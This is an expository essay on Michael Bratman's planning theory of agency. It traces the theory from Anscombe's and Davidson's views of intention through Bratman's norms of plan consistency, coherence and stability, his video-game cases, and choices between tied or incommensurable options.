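# Bratman's Planning Theory of Agency: Consistency, Coherence and Stability of Plans

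## What an intention was thought to be before the planning theory

The American philosopher Michael Bratman has developed the planning theory of agency, an account of intention and practical rationality, since about 1980. It starts from the fact that people settle in advance what they are going to do, usually in outline, and then do much of their later thinking within that outline. Bratman calls creatures who do this planning agents. He also holds that plans are subject to norms. Roughly, a person's plans should fit together and fit her beliefs, she should settle on the means to her ends while there is still time, and she should not keep reopening what she has decided. Philosophers have argued for decades about what gives these norms their force, if they have any, and computer scientists have built machines based on the theory.

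The philosophers Bratman was answering had mostly asked what makes behaviour intentional, and many of them thought a good answer would not treat intentions as a separate kind of mental state.

### Three uses of one word

A woman waves to a friend across the street. Her wave is intentional, unlike a twitch of the arm. At home she fills the kettle with the intention of making tea, a further aim that explains what she is doing. On Wednesday she also intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday, though she has not packed or looked up how to get to the airport. Bratman calls this last kind a future-directed intention, which is an intention held now to do something later.

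Anscombe (1957) opened *Intention* with these three uses, and she doubted that the word simply has three meanings. Finding what unites them is still the main task of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). Anscombe approached the problem through action. She proposed that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a person's reason for acting. A person rejects the question by replying "I didn't know I was doing that", but accepts and answers it by replying "For no particular reason".

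In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which fills a house's water supply, which poisons the people inside. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping; if asked why he is pumping, he can answer that he is filling the water supply, and so on to the poisoning. Each answer gives an intention with which he does the thing he was asked about. Nothing in the example requires a separate inner act of intending behind his movements.

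Near the end of the book, Anscombe briefly discusses intentions for the future. She held that what she had found about present action also applies to them, so "I am going to do it" expresses an intention when the same question "Why?" applies. Even her opening division puts little emphasis on states of mind. Its first item is the *expression* of an intention, as when someone announces "I'm going for a walk", and having an intention is not on the list. *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* (2017) is about this detail. Some of her followers have since argued that a person who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already, in a thin sense, on the way to doing so, and that no further state of intending is necessary. But it's hard to see what someone who intends to blink at three tomorrow afternoon is already doing to carry out that intention.

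In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) called Anscombe's *Intention* ground-breaking and credited it with starting a long tradition of treating intentional action as the basic case. He meant to depart from that tradition, but the version he had most directly in view owed more to Donald Davidson.

### The desire-belief model

Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints the 1963 paper in which he gave the approach its classic form. He argued that a person who acts for a reason has some favourable attitude (a want, a sense of duty, a passing urge) toward actions of a certain kind, and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. He called this pair her primary reason. For example, if a cook wants to improve the taste of the stew and believes that sage will do it, that want and belief give her some reason to add sage.

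The want and the belief must also cause the action. Suppose the cook has both but picks up the sage thinking it is parsley. She has a reason to add sage and she adds it, but not for that reason, because on Davidson's account the reason did not cause her action. Causation alone is not enough, however. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The want and the belief cause the movement, but the climber doesn't let go intentionally. They have to cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson came to despair of saying in general what the right way is.

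Davidson held in 1963 that when James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, the phrase "the intention of pleasing his mother" names nothing, although it looks like the name of something in James. The phrase redescribes his churchgoing by giving the reason for it. On this view, there are only James's attitudes and the trip to church that they caused.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gave the nickname "glue theory" to the view that the intention in an action is just whatever sticks the action to a suitable desire and belief. The theory is appealing because, as Ferrero notes in his survey of Davidson's views in *Intention*, one pair of attitudes both justifies the action, at least from the agent's point of view, and causally explains it, with no mysterious acts of will.

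On the desire-belief model, an intention, whether for now or for later, is nothing more than suitable desires and beliefs. Suppose a woman intends to fly on Sunday. She has not acted yet, but the model still treats her intention as some combination of desires and beliefs about Sunday. Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland all defended reductions of this sort in the 1970s.

The most exact statement of it is more recent. According to Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, a person intends some outcome if she meets three conditions:

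1. She desires the outcome.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the outcome more likely.
3. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would move her to begin behaving that way, without any further practical reasoning.

The Sunday traveller meets all three conditions. She wants to be home, she believes that Sunday will come and that boarding the plane then will get her there, and she would set off once she thought the moment had arrived. The third condition is mainly what separates an intention from an idle wish, and it depends on how strongly she is motivated to act. The motivational force behind an action is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the person expects the action to raise the chance of satisfying it. If a desire has strength 10 and an action raises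 the chance from 20 to 70 per cent, the force is 10 × 0.5 = 5. A rival desire of strength 4 can produce a force of at most 4, even if acting on it would raise the chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent. If opposing desires would win, the third condition fails and the person has a desire but not an intention.

Sinhababu offers these as sufficient conditions and as an account of how intentions happen to work in human beings. He accepts that an artificial intelligence built according to Bratman's theory could have intentions made of something else. The model still has able defenders, though its most famous proponent had abandoned it by the mid-1970s.

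### Davidson's all-out judgment

Davidson admitted that he had once expected intending to be easy to explain once he had explained acting with an intention. He found it harder to explain than acting with an intention or acting intentionally, and came to think both depended on it. The case that changed his mind was that of a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything about it. The man need not have deliberated, or even decided. There is no action to redescribe, so the intention must be a state of the man. If that state can exist before an action, it would be odd for it to vanish when the action starts. Someone writing the word "action" already intends to write the *c* while still writing the *a*, and it's difficult to find a difference between that attitude and the intention he had just before he began writing.

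Davidson argued that intending to do something is different from believing that one will do it. A man pressing hard on his pen may intend to make ten legible carbon copies while doubting that he is succeeding. If the tenth copy comes out legible, he still made it intentionally. Reasons for intending to do something also differ from evidence that one will do it. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to shorten sail because he doesn't want to capsize, but the squall and the risk of capsizing are not by themselves evidence that he will. Intending is different from wanting too. Davidson might want to go to London next week but have no intention of going, because the trip would interfere with things he wants more.

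Davidson's positive proposal is based on the logical form of wants. A person might want to eat something sweet and also want to avoid eating poison. One might write these wants as general rules, that any eating of something sweet is desirable and that any eating of something poisonous is undesirable. The rules together imply that eating a poisoned sweet is both desirable and undesirable, which is a contradiction, though the person's wants were consistent. The rules must therefore have the wrong form. Davidson concluded that a want corresponds to a weaker judgment, which he called prima facie, that an action is desirable *in so far as* it has some feature. A person can hold any number of these judgments on opposite sides of a question, and none of them is enough to act on.

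To act, she has to judge, without the qualification, that the action is desirable. He called this an all-out judgment, and on his later view an intention for the future is simply an all-out judgment in favour of a future action of one's own.

An obvious difficulty is that before the time comes there is no particular action to judge, only a kind of action, and every kind has bad instances. No sane person approves of eating just anything sweet. Davidson's answer was that the judgment takes the person's present beliefs about the future for granted. Someone who intends to eat something sweet does not expect it to be poisoned, so her approval does not cover poisoned sweets. She need not add "unless it is poisoned" to what she intends, and she could never finish the list of such additions. In another of Davidson's examples, he intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow and expects to be hungry.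 Saying that he intends to eat *if* hungry would be true but less accurate, because it leaves out that expectation. He simply intends to eat, and that intention implies the conditional one.

This led him to compare an intention about the future to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given what the person now knows and believes. If her view of the situation turns out to be wrong, she has no general reason to do as she intended. He wrote that a present intention need not be anything like a resolve or a commitment.

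Bratman thought the comparison misleading on this point because it makes it easy to overlook the pressures on people to stick with what they have decided. Ferrero objects more generally that the account covers what leads up to an intention but almost nothing of what the intention does afterwards, in framing later deliberation and coordinating one action with another. This is more a gap than an error. An all-out judgment might well stay in a person's memory and serve as a premise when she thinks about means, but Davidson didn't develop the idea.

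Equating an intention with a favourable judgment of an action has problems of its own. People conclude that they ought to quit smoking and still decide to carry on. Davidson replied that the smoker judges that the considerations he has in view favour quitting, but his all-out judgment favours smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers have found this convincing. Bratman added that people also choose between options they judge to be equally good, so a judgment that one is better cannot explain the choice.

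### Reasons and requirements

So far "reason" has meant whatever consideration moved the agent, which Davidson acknowledged is a thin notion. A ruler may start a war because he believes it will end all wars. His belief is false, but it is still his reason in the sense that it explains what he did. A *normative* reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an act. If a bridge has collapsed, that is a normative reason to take another road, whether or not the driver knows about it. Normative reasons have weights, so if the other road is icy, the driver must compare the reasons on each side.

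A *rational requirement* is a demand that a person's attitudes fit together. If someone believes both that a shop closes at five and that it closes at six, we can tell that she has gone wrong without knowing anything about the shop. The demand is strict, whereas a reason is one consideration among others. She can meet it by giving up either belief. Philosophers call such a requirement "wide scope" because it applies to the combination of attitudes and doesn't specify which one to keep. In a review of Bratman's later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer similarly explains Bratman's demands on plans by saying that a person who disregards them shows herself to be incompetent.

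A poisoner who has worked out every step may meet all the requirements of consistency and coherence and still have no good reason for anything he is doing. It is also possible for someone whose thinking is muddled to happen to do what she has most reason to do.

Intentions seem to be subject to requirements that don't apply to desires. Bratman wanted to play basketball one day and also wanted to finish a paper that day, knowing that he could not do both. That was not irrational, but if he had *intended* to do both, with the same knowledge, he would have been open to criticism. A defender of the desire-belief model, on which intending is only a matter of desiring and believing, has to explain this difference. She might say that anyone who intends to do something believes she will do it, so the conflict is between beliefs. But the man with the carbon copies intends something he doubts he will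 achieve. Bratman did not present this as a refutation. He described his case against the model in that paper as indirect, because he would build a theory that treats intentions as distinct states and let readers judge whether it was better.

Anscombe and the early Davidson had begun with action and turned to intentions for the future only later. Bratman proposed to begin with the future-directed intention and ask what it does in a person's life. This raises a puzzle, which the interim-report view makes sharper. Bratman asked, "Why bother with intentions for the future?" Why not decide when the time comes? For example, a traveller decides on Wednesday to fly on Sunday. If flying is still the best thing for her to do on Sunday, she could have worked that out then. If it isn't, she would do better without Wednesday's decision. Either way, the early decision seems useless or harmful, and it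 took some effort to make.

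## Partial plans and the demands on them, 1981 to 1987

Bratman rejected two assumptions behind the puzzle about Wednesday's decision. The first is that the traveller could work out what to do just as easily on Sunday as on Wednesday, and the second is that nothing she or anyone else does in the meantime depends on the answer. He worked out his alternative in a series of papers, including "Intention and Means-End Reasoning" (1981) and "Taking Plans Seriously" (1983), and developed their main themes in a book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

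### Why people plan

Thinking a question through takes time and attention, and people often have little of either when they need to act. They are not, in Bratman's phrase, "frictionless deliberators". On Sunday afternoon the traveller may be tired, packing, or in the middle of a conversation. If she decides on Wednesday, when she has a free hour, the thinking she does then can still guide her on Sunday. Bratman described this as a way of "extending the influence of Reason on our lives".

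People also have to coordinate. The traveller's spouse is going to meet her plane and needs to know which one. The traveller also has to coordinate her own plans. What she can arrange for the weekend depends on when she is leaving, so she can't settle it until she has decided about Sunday.

Someone can have one of these two reasons for planning without the other. A being who could think through any question instantly would not need to decide on Wednesday in order to save effort on Sunday. She might still need to do so for the sake of her spouse, who lacks her powers and can't work out from her desires and beliefs which flight she will choose. Most people have both reasons most of the time. Bratman called the ability to settle on coordinating plans "a kind of universal means", because it helps with goals of very different sorts. His case for planning therefore doesn't depend on what a person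 wants.

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, states that not all goal-directed agents are planning agents, and Ferrero (2022), in *Introduction to Part 7*, treats planning agency as one kind of goal-directed agency among others. Ferrero illustrates the difference by contrasting following a trail of breadcrumbs with building a house. Following the trail takes a long time and may lead somewhere the follower badly wants to go, but at each point she only has to find the next crumb. A builder has to order the timber before she needs it and leave room for a staircase she hasn't designed yet.

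An animal that always did whatever looked best at the moment could pursue goals for its whole life. If it were following a trail of crumbs, a desire to reach the end and a belief about where the next crumb is would be enough to keep it going. It could even act for reasons in Davidson's sense. But it would never have decided in advance what to do, so it would have no plans that could conflict.

### What plans are like

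The word "plan" can mean a series of steps, such as one might write on paper, or the state of mind of a person who has a plan. Someone who has read a scheme for robbing a bank knows a plan in the first sense, but she has one in the second only if she means to rob the bank. Bratman uses the word for the state of mind. Intentions are the building blocks of plans, and plans are "intentions writ large", a phrase from the 1987 book that Makowski quotes in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (2016). Makowski notes that Bratman often switches between the two terms. An intention to drink a glass of wine is hardly a plan, unless the person also has to find an open shop.

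Plans are usually partial. Bratman plans to visit his sister in Boston next month and knows that he needs an airline ticket, but he hasn't decided how to get from the airport to her house. He can leave that for later because he trusts himself to settle it in time. Settling every detail now would be a mistake, because it would take more thought than people have to spare and he will know more about trains and taxis closer to the time. Some plans could hardly be complete at the start. Someone who plans to become a lawyer, a case Makowski mentions, can't lay out the whole course in advance.

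Plans are also hierarchical, with means placed under the ends they serve. Someone plans to buy a ticket because she plans to take a trip, so she can revise one level and keep the level above it. If Bratman plans to visit his sister and finds that the trains from the airport aren't running, he can take a taxi instead. Desires can also be vague, and people often want one thing for the sake of another. But unlike a plan, a vague desire doesn't have to become more definite as time passes. Someone can rationally want to see Boston for thirty years and never look up a flight.

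An intention normally controls what a person does when the time for action comes. If she still has the intention, sees that the time has come, and nothing interferes, she acts on it or at least tries to. A desire may or may not affect what she does. It is ordinary for the traveller to want to stay another night, right up until the plane takes off, and do nothing about it. But if she *intends* to take a cab at six, notices that it is six, and makes no move toward the street, her inaction would call for an explanation.

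A person who has formed an intention also normally treats the question of what to do as closed, and Bratman's norm of plan stability says that some resistance to reopening it is rational. His theory of reconsideration addresses how much resistance is rational and when new information should overcome it. Desires have no comparable norm, because wanting to fly on Sunday doesn't close the question of whether to fly.

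Defenders of the desire-belief model can match conduct control most easily of all the features, and Sinhababu made it his third condition for intending. The planning theory adds more about the thinking a person does before it is time to act, and about how that thinking can go wrong.

### The demands stated exactly

Bratman's early work contains four demands on how a person's intentions fit together at a single time. They hold other things being equal, so he allowed for exceptions.

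- **Internal consistency.** It should be possible for her to carry out her entire plan.
- **Consistency with belief.** It should be possible for her to carry out her entire plan while her beliefs are true.
- **Agglomeration.** If it is rational for her to intend one thing and rational for her to intend another, it should not be irrational for her to intend both together.
- **Means-end coherence.** Her plans should include sub-plans about means and preliminary steps, and these should be at least as extensive as she believes is now required for doing what she plans.

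In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman called a person's intentions weakly consistent if they could all fit into one overall plan that contains no contradiction, and strongly consistent if that plan could also fit her beliefs. Only the stronger condition is of much use to her, because she needs a plan for the world she thinks she is in. A plan to drive across a bridge at noon may contain no contradiction, but it is no use to her if she believes the bridge has collapsed.

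Conditional intentions need their own rule. When someone intends to take a cab if it rains, Bratman counts that part of the plan as carried out if it stays dry. Otherwise nobody could consistently plan for both rain and dry weather.

The definitions refer to one overall plan because checking intentions in pairs would not be enough. Suppose the traveller intends to visit a museum, have lunch with a colleague and finish a report, all on Saturday afternoon, but has time for only two of the three. She can't do everything she intends, even though each pair of intentions is consistent with her beliefs. Since she plans in order to coordinate all these activities, she must be able to combine her intentions. The early papers introduce agglomeration as part of this argument. Bratman's later work treats it as a norm with its own name, and the *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*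 lists "agglomerativity" beside consistency, means-end coherence and stability. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, credits Gideon Yaffe with the wording he uses there.

Agglomeration is also a problem for the idea that intentions have to be consistent only because they involve beliefs. The philosopher H. P. Grice held that a person who intends to do something wills it and believes that, as a result, she will do it. Bratman doubted, as Davidson had, that intending always involves this belief. He might intend to stop at a bookstore on his way home without believing that he will, because he knows he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bike and forget.

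One might weaken Grice's condition so that the person only has to think success more likely than not, but then agglomeration fails. If she thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of doing each of two unrelated things, she meets the condition for each, but the chance that she does both is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. She could rationally intend each thing but not the two together, so her intentions would no longer combine into a plan. Bratman's own demand avoids the problem because it requires only that her plans not conflict with what she believes, not that she believe she will succeed. Someone can violate this demand by intending to stop at the bookstore while believing that he won't, but other things equal he is then irrational.

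The word "now" is important in the statement of means-end coherence. On Wednesday the traveller has no idea how she will get to the airport, and this is not a flaw in her plan. If she still has no idea at half past six on Sunday evening, with the plane leaving at eight, she is means-end incoherent. Without the reference to time, every partial plan would violate the demand, and almost all plans are partial.

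Later philosophers have found that even this requirement needs qualifying. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, reports an example from John Broome about a man who intends to fly to Venice and has to wake at six to catch his plane. He needn't intend to wake at six, because he knows his neighbour's donkey will wake him then, as it does every morning. Broome's version of the requirement therefore covers only means that the person believes won't happen unless she intends them. Bratman had made a related point about skill. A basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot may know that he has to stop on his left foot to do it, but his plan needn't include such details, because he has the skill to carry them out without planning them.

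### The flight to San Francisco

Bratman's example of the Sunday flight shows how the demands work together. The traveller has settled on flying back to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not decided how to get from her hotel to the airport. Because she has to fill in her plan in time, she now has to solve this problem. The gap in her plan also determines what is worth thinking about for the moment, which includes ways of getting to the airport but not the opening hours of the hotel pool.

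She could get there by the afternoon limousine, but she also plans to meet an old friend then, and she can't do both. Taking the limousine would make her plans inconsistent given her beliefs, so she rules it out. Bratman calls this the filter of admissibility. It removes options that don't fit with what the person already intends. Computer scientists later built a version of it into software.

The limousine may be the cheapest and most comfortable way to travel. She doesn't weigh those advantages against the pleasure of seeing her friend, because she has already decided to meet her friend. Doing so would mean reconsidering the meeting, which she is free to do but normally won't.

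This leaves a cab or a bus after she has seen her friend, since either would get her to the airport and fit her other plans. She now weighs the cab's speed and convenience against its cost, and the desire-belief model describes this part of her thinking quite well. She decides to take a cab at six and adds this to her plan. When she sees that it is six, she goes to find one.

The traveller has to compare two options, while someone who had only desires and beliefs on Sunday afternoon would have to compare every combination of staying or leaving, seeing the friend or not, and travelling by one means or another.

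### Framework reasons

Suppose we ask the traveller why she is thinking about cabs and buses at all. She can answer that she intends to fly this evening. If we ask why she isn't considering the limousine, she can answer that she is meeting a friend. These are good answers. They explain why she is choosing between the cab and the bus, but neither mentions an advantage of the cab or a drawback of the bus.

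Bratman says that intentions supply "framework reasons", which affect what it is rational for a person to decide by fixing which options are relevant and which are admissible. They are not weighed alongside considerations such as the speed of the cab and the price of the bus. Her intention to fly is therefore not an extra advantage of flying. The reasons for taking the flight are still those that made it a good idea on Wednesday, such as being home for work on Monday.

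Bratman gave a pragmatic account of how framework reasons can have force without being reasons of the ordinary kind. He assumed that practical rationality is ultimately a matter of satisfying rational desires, and argued that people with limited time and a need to coordinate satisfy more of those desires if they have plans that work in this way. On this account, a framework reason gets its force from the usefulness of the whole system. He defended the demand for consistency on the same grounds, since plans that can't all succeed are poor tools for coordination. Critics later asked why the general usefulness of planning should give a person any reason to be consistent when consistency does her no good.

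### Two linked video games

Bratman used a series of cases about video games to argue against what he called the Simple View, that a person intends to do whatever she does intentionally. This view is natural to assume if intentions are distinct states of mind with their own demands.

In the first case, a player has to guide a missile into a target in a game. The game is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in just the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, which seems acceptable. In the second case, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. Again he hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so he must have intended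 to hit that as well. The two intentions still don't conflict.

In the third case, the two games are linked, and he knows he can't hit both targets. If he is about to hit both at the same moment, the machines shut down and he wins nothing. Hitting either one earns a reward, and he decides it is worth trying for both.

Some invented numbers show why this is sensible. Suppose that he has a 30 per cent chance with each missile, that the chances are independent, and that the missiles always arrive together. If he plays one game, he has a 30 per cent chance of the reward. If he plays both, there is a 9 per cent chance that both missiles are on course and the machines shut down, but a 42 per cent chance that exactly one is, so he does better by playing both.

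Now suppose he hits target 1. He does so intentionally, just as before. The Simple View implies that he intends to hit target 1 and, since he is treating the targets alike, that he also intends to hit target 2. But he knows he can't hit both, so these intentions would violate the demand for strong consistency and he would be irrational. He isn't irrational, because trying for both targets is a reasonable strategy. Bratman concluded that he has neither intention and that the Simple View is false.

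A defender of the Simple View could say that only intentions about the future need to be consistent, and that the player's intentions are about what he is doing now. Bratman answered that the player may have planned the games that morning, and it would be strange if his intentions no longer had to be consistent once he sat down to play. We don't hold beliefs about the present to a lower standard of consistency than beliefs about the future. A defender could also say that the reward justifies an exception. But the player gets his better odds by *trying* to hit each target, and Bratman saw no need for him to intend to hit each one as well.

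In Bratman's case, it seems to me that the player intentionally hits target 1, and not just one of the two targets. He watches each target separately and corrects each missile by what he sees, and he stops trying for target 1 because he sees that he has hit that very target. If he had a single gun and only enough skill to fire in the general direction of two targets standing close together, he would have hit target 1 without specifically aiming at it. It would then be right to say that he intentionally hit one of the two targets but didn't intentionally hit target 1.

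Bratman mentioned that the player may intend to try for each target, to hit target 1 if he can and likewise target 2, or just to hit one of the two. Any of these intentions can lead him to hit target 1 intentionally, and none of them conflicts with the others. Bratman said that hitting target 1 is in the "motivational potential" of such an intention. He introduced the term to distinguish what a person intends from what she may do intentionally in carrying it out, and left a full account of the difference for later.

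Bratman argues that the player doesn't intend to hit target 1, even though he steers a missile at it with all his skill. One might object that trying is a sign of intending. Anscombe had written that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and trying might seem an even better sign of intending. Bratman's reply relies on the role of intentions in plans. If the player had settled on hitting target 1, he would have had to rule out hitting target 2, as the traveller ruled out the limousine, but he doesn't rule it out.

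The same test applies to more familiar actions. Someone intends to run a marathon and knows that it will wear down her sneakers, a family heirloom. If she notices this as she runs and carries on, she probably wears them down intentionally. But she doesn't look for ways to wear them down, because the wear is only an effect she expects. She would look for a way to get to the track by nine, since that is part of her plan.

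Some philosophers think that the player does intend to hit each target and that he is rational. According to Núñez, they argue that trying to do something implies intending to do it, or that having a goal is having an intention. Some of them have concluded that rationality doesn't require consistent intentions at all. Núñez points out that they could instead accept a weaker norm, which says that a person who intends one thing must not intend a second if she believes that *intending* the second would prevent the first. The player can satisfy this norm because he is a poor enough shot that he believes intending to hit target 2 won't stop him from hitting target 1. If target 2 were so easy that he was sure to hit it once he intended to, intending to hit both would be self-defeating and the norm would forbid it.

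The traveller still could not add the limousine to her plans under the weaker norm, because she believes that if she intended to take it, she would take it and miss her friend. So most everyday planning would look the same on either view. The views differ over cases in which success is in doubt, and there, using the weaker norm to defend the player's two intentions has a drawback. It permits him to intend to hit target 1 and to intend to hit target 2, but he can't rationally intend to hit both, since he knows that is impossible. His intentions would therefore fail to agglomerate. He could not put them into one plan and arrange the rest of his day around it, which on Bratman's theory is a large part of what intentions are for.

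## How a plan settles what evaluation leaves open

The Sunday traveller took a cab because its speed and convenience were worth the fare to her. If she had valued the cab and the bus equally, she would still have needed to get to the airport. Her reasons would have ruled out walking but not settled whether to take the cab or the bus. Philosophers call it underdetermination when a person's reasons and values do not single out one option.

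Evaluation can underdetermine a choice in at least three ways. Two options may be equally good. They may be good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't equal. Or a person may think she has enough reason to choose an option without thinking it is better than the alternative. All three are problems for Davidson's view that an intention is an all-out judgment in favour of an action, and exact ties show the problem most simply.

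### Exact ties

Bratman made the criticism in 1985, in *Davidson's Theory of Intention*. An all-out judgment in favour of an action is implicitly a comparison with the alternatives, and Bratman asked which comparison Davidson had in mind. Davidson could mean a weak judgment, that the action is at least as desirable as any alternative, or a strong one, that it is more desirable than every alternative. Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, sets out the argument with Bratman's example of a man who finds two bookstores equally attractive and can stop at either, but not both.

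If an intention is a weak judgment, the man intends to stop at each bookstore, because he judges that stopping at each is at least as desirable as anything else he could do. But he knows he can't stop at both, so he can't rationally intend the two together, and his intentions fail to agglomerate. If an intention is a strong judgment that one option is better than the others, he intends neither for as long as the bookstores look equally good to him. In fact, people in his position choose a bookstore and go there without first having to persuade themselves that it is the better one. Bratman concluded that intending to do something is different from judging it best.

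Ulatowski defends Davidson by pointing out that an all-out judgment takes account of everything relevant that a person wants and believes, which could include his plans. This defense works only if the person already has a plan. If the man has arranged to meet a friend at one of the bookstores, it is more desirable to go there. If he has arranged nothing, his first plan for the afternoon has to come from something other than an all-out judgment.

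*Continuing on* (Titelbaum 2020) takes up Bratman's other example, a drive to San Francisco. Highway 280 and Highway 101 are equally good routes, and Bratman decides to take 280 long before he reaches the junction. The decision doesn't change his opinion of the two roads, but it does change the rest of his planning. If he needs petrol, he now looks for a station on 280, and if he has a parcel to collect from a shop beside 101, he leaves it for another day. He can tell a friend who wants a lift where to wait. At the junction he takes the turn for 280 without comparing the roads again.

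He couldn't have got any of this from his judgment that 280 and 101 are equally good, because that judgment gives him no more reason to send his friend to one road than to the other.

### Picking at random

Tossing a coin is a good way to choose between equally good roads, and the planning theory allows it. But the toss doesn't replace a plan, because the driver still has to settle on the road the coin picks. If he is ready to toss again at the junction, the friend waiting by the road can't rely on the toss he made at breakfast.

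Suppose he needs to meet his friend and collect his parcel from a shop on whichever road he takes. If he tosses a separate coin for the road, the meeting place and the shop, the chance that all three match is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, since the friend and the parcel each have an even chance of being on the road he takes. If he tosses once for the road and plans the other two around the result, they are sure to match. He can make the first choice at random as long as the later ones follow from it.

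Ulatowski argues that planning only sidesteps the problem of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves midway between two equally appetising bales of hay because it can't decide between them. His reason is that someone who settles on one of two equal options still can't show that it is the right one. In his example, Colleen expects to find two rows of Pepsi in a shop's refrigerator and plans to buy a bottle from the left-hand row. When she gets there she finds three rows, and it isn't clear whether her plan covers the leftmost one. Ulatowski says that if she can abandon the plan on the spot, she had no use for it.

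Colleen had little use for a plan that specified which bottle to buy, because nothing else she was doing depended on it. She could have left her plan partial, intending just to buy a Pepsi, and reached for the nearest one. The driver has more use for a specific plan, because other plans involving a friend and a parcel depend on the choice. Ulatowski is right that planning doesn't show the chosen option to be more desirable, since in these cases neither option is more desirable than the other.

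### Incomparable values

Unlike many choices between bottles of Pepsi, most difficult choices are not exact ties. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, calls two options incommensurate if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. (Other writers say "incommensurable" or "incomparable".) For instance, cooking at home is healthier and cheaper than ordering a takeaway, but the takeaway is tastier and less trouble.

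Two options can be neither better nor worse than each other without being equally good. Slightly improving one of them is a way to tell. If A and B are equally good, anything better than A is also better than B. So if 280 and 101 are exactly equal, the offer of a free coffee on 280 makes it the better route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a woman called Kay who finds a beach holiday with her children neither better nor worse than a different holiday. A seven-day version of the beach holiday would be slightly better than the one she first had in mind, but she still doesn't find it better than the alternative. So the original two holidays weren't equally good.

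Jean-Paul Sartre described a much graver choice faced by one of his students during the German occupation of France. The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French forces in England. But he lived alone with his mother, and with her elder son dead and her husband inclined to collaborate with the Germans, he was her one consolation. He could be sure of helping her if he stayed, whereas if he left he might end up in a Spanish camp or behind a desk and do nothing for the cause. Bratman treats this as a conflict of non-comparable values. Suppose the young man learned that the Free French had slightly better rations than he had thought. Leaving would become a little more attractive, but no one would expect this to settle his choice.

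Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, uses the Genesis story of Abraham and Isaac, in which God commands Abraham to take his son to a mountain in the land of Moriah and sacrifice him there. If obedience to God and the life of a son are incommensurable, Abraham's reasons require him neither to set out nor to stay at home. This would still be true if the mountain were a day's walk nearer, which would make obeying less trouble.

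People treat choices like these differently from ties. Elson notes that a house-hunter may conclude that a small place near work and a bigger one further out are incommensurate, but she will usually keep agonising instead of rolling a die. The philosopher Ruth Chang took this as a sign that the further thinking achieves something. She argued that people can create reasons by an act of will, within the limits set by their other reasons. Elson doubts this because people also sensibly keep thinking when one option already looks best. He once found what seemed to be the best travel insurance for a trip to Texas, kept searching, and then bought that same policy. The extra time made him more confident that he wasn't wasting money, but it didn't involve creating any reasons.

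Philosophers also disagree about what incommensurability is. Joseph Raz held that in such cases the options can't be compared at all, and that a person has to choose by an act of will among the options their reasons permit. Elson thinks it is vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether someone is tall. Others suspect that one option is better but people can't tell which. If this last view were right, the young man would have more reason to keep thinking. But he can't think for ever, and on all these views he has to commit himself to staying or leaving before he has judged that either is best.

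### Weak support

In Bratman (2017), *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, the young man judges that his considerations "weakly favor" staying with his mother, but not that they strongly favour it. He could say the same of joining the Free French. Weak support makes an option reasonable to choose without placing it above its rival, and several options can have it at once. An intention has to be more exclusive. If he intends to stay, he can't also intend to leave, and he should start looking for work near home.

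Suppose instead that the traveller thinks the cab is slightly better than the bus. Her evaluation now picks out the cab, so her choice isn't underdetermined, but she may still not have decided, perhaps because she is waiting to hear about the traffic. A small rise in the fare would reverse her preference, and a shower of rain would reverse it back, if the preference is slight enough. If she acted only on her current judgment, her friend could not rely on her leaving at six. Bratman's norm of stability concerns how far a decision should withstand such changes.

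### Policies about weights

Someone who keeps facing the same kind of conflict can settle it with a general policy. Bratman extended his theory from single plans to policies, which are intentions about recurring situations. A person might have a policy of wearing a seat belt whenever she drives. Bratman also allows for policies about how much weight to give a consideration when deliberating.

Suppose a mother is choosing between two jobs and scores each out of ten for pay and for the time it would leave her with her children. An office job scores 5 for pay and 6 for time, and a sales job scores 8 and 4. If she counts pay and time equally, the sales job wins by 12 to 11. If she has a policy of giving time with her children double weight, the office job wins, because 5 + (2 × 6) = 17 and 8 + (2 × 4) = 16. She scores each job's pay and time the same in both calculations.

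If pay and time with one's children are incommensurable, there is no correct weighting for a parent to discover. If she adopts a policy of giving more weight to time with her children, another parent who counts the two equally is not making a mistake. Her policy settles a question that her judgments about value leave open. It is also more useful to her than a decision about one job, because she can apply it again when she has to choose between a weekend shift and a school play. Like any intention, it has to be consistent with her others, so she couldn't combine it with a policy of always taking the better-paid job.

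Policies can be too general to settle a choice. Bratman imagines that Sartre's young man has a standing plan to give due regard to duties of loyalty. He could keep to that plan whether he stayed or left, because he has loyalties on both sides. He would need a more definite policy, such as giving his family more weight than his country.

### What a decision does to a person's reasons

It is hard to explain how a decision can matter if the options were equal in merit. Deciding on 280 may have given the driver a reason to take it, but it seems implausible that he could make a road better just by choosing it. If the decision gave him no reason, it seems to have changed nothing, and he might as well ignore it.

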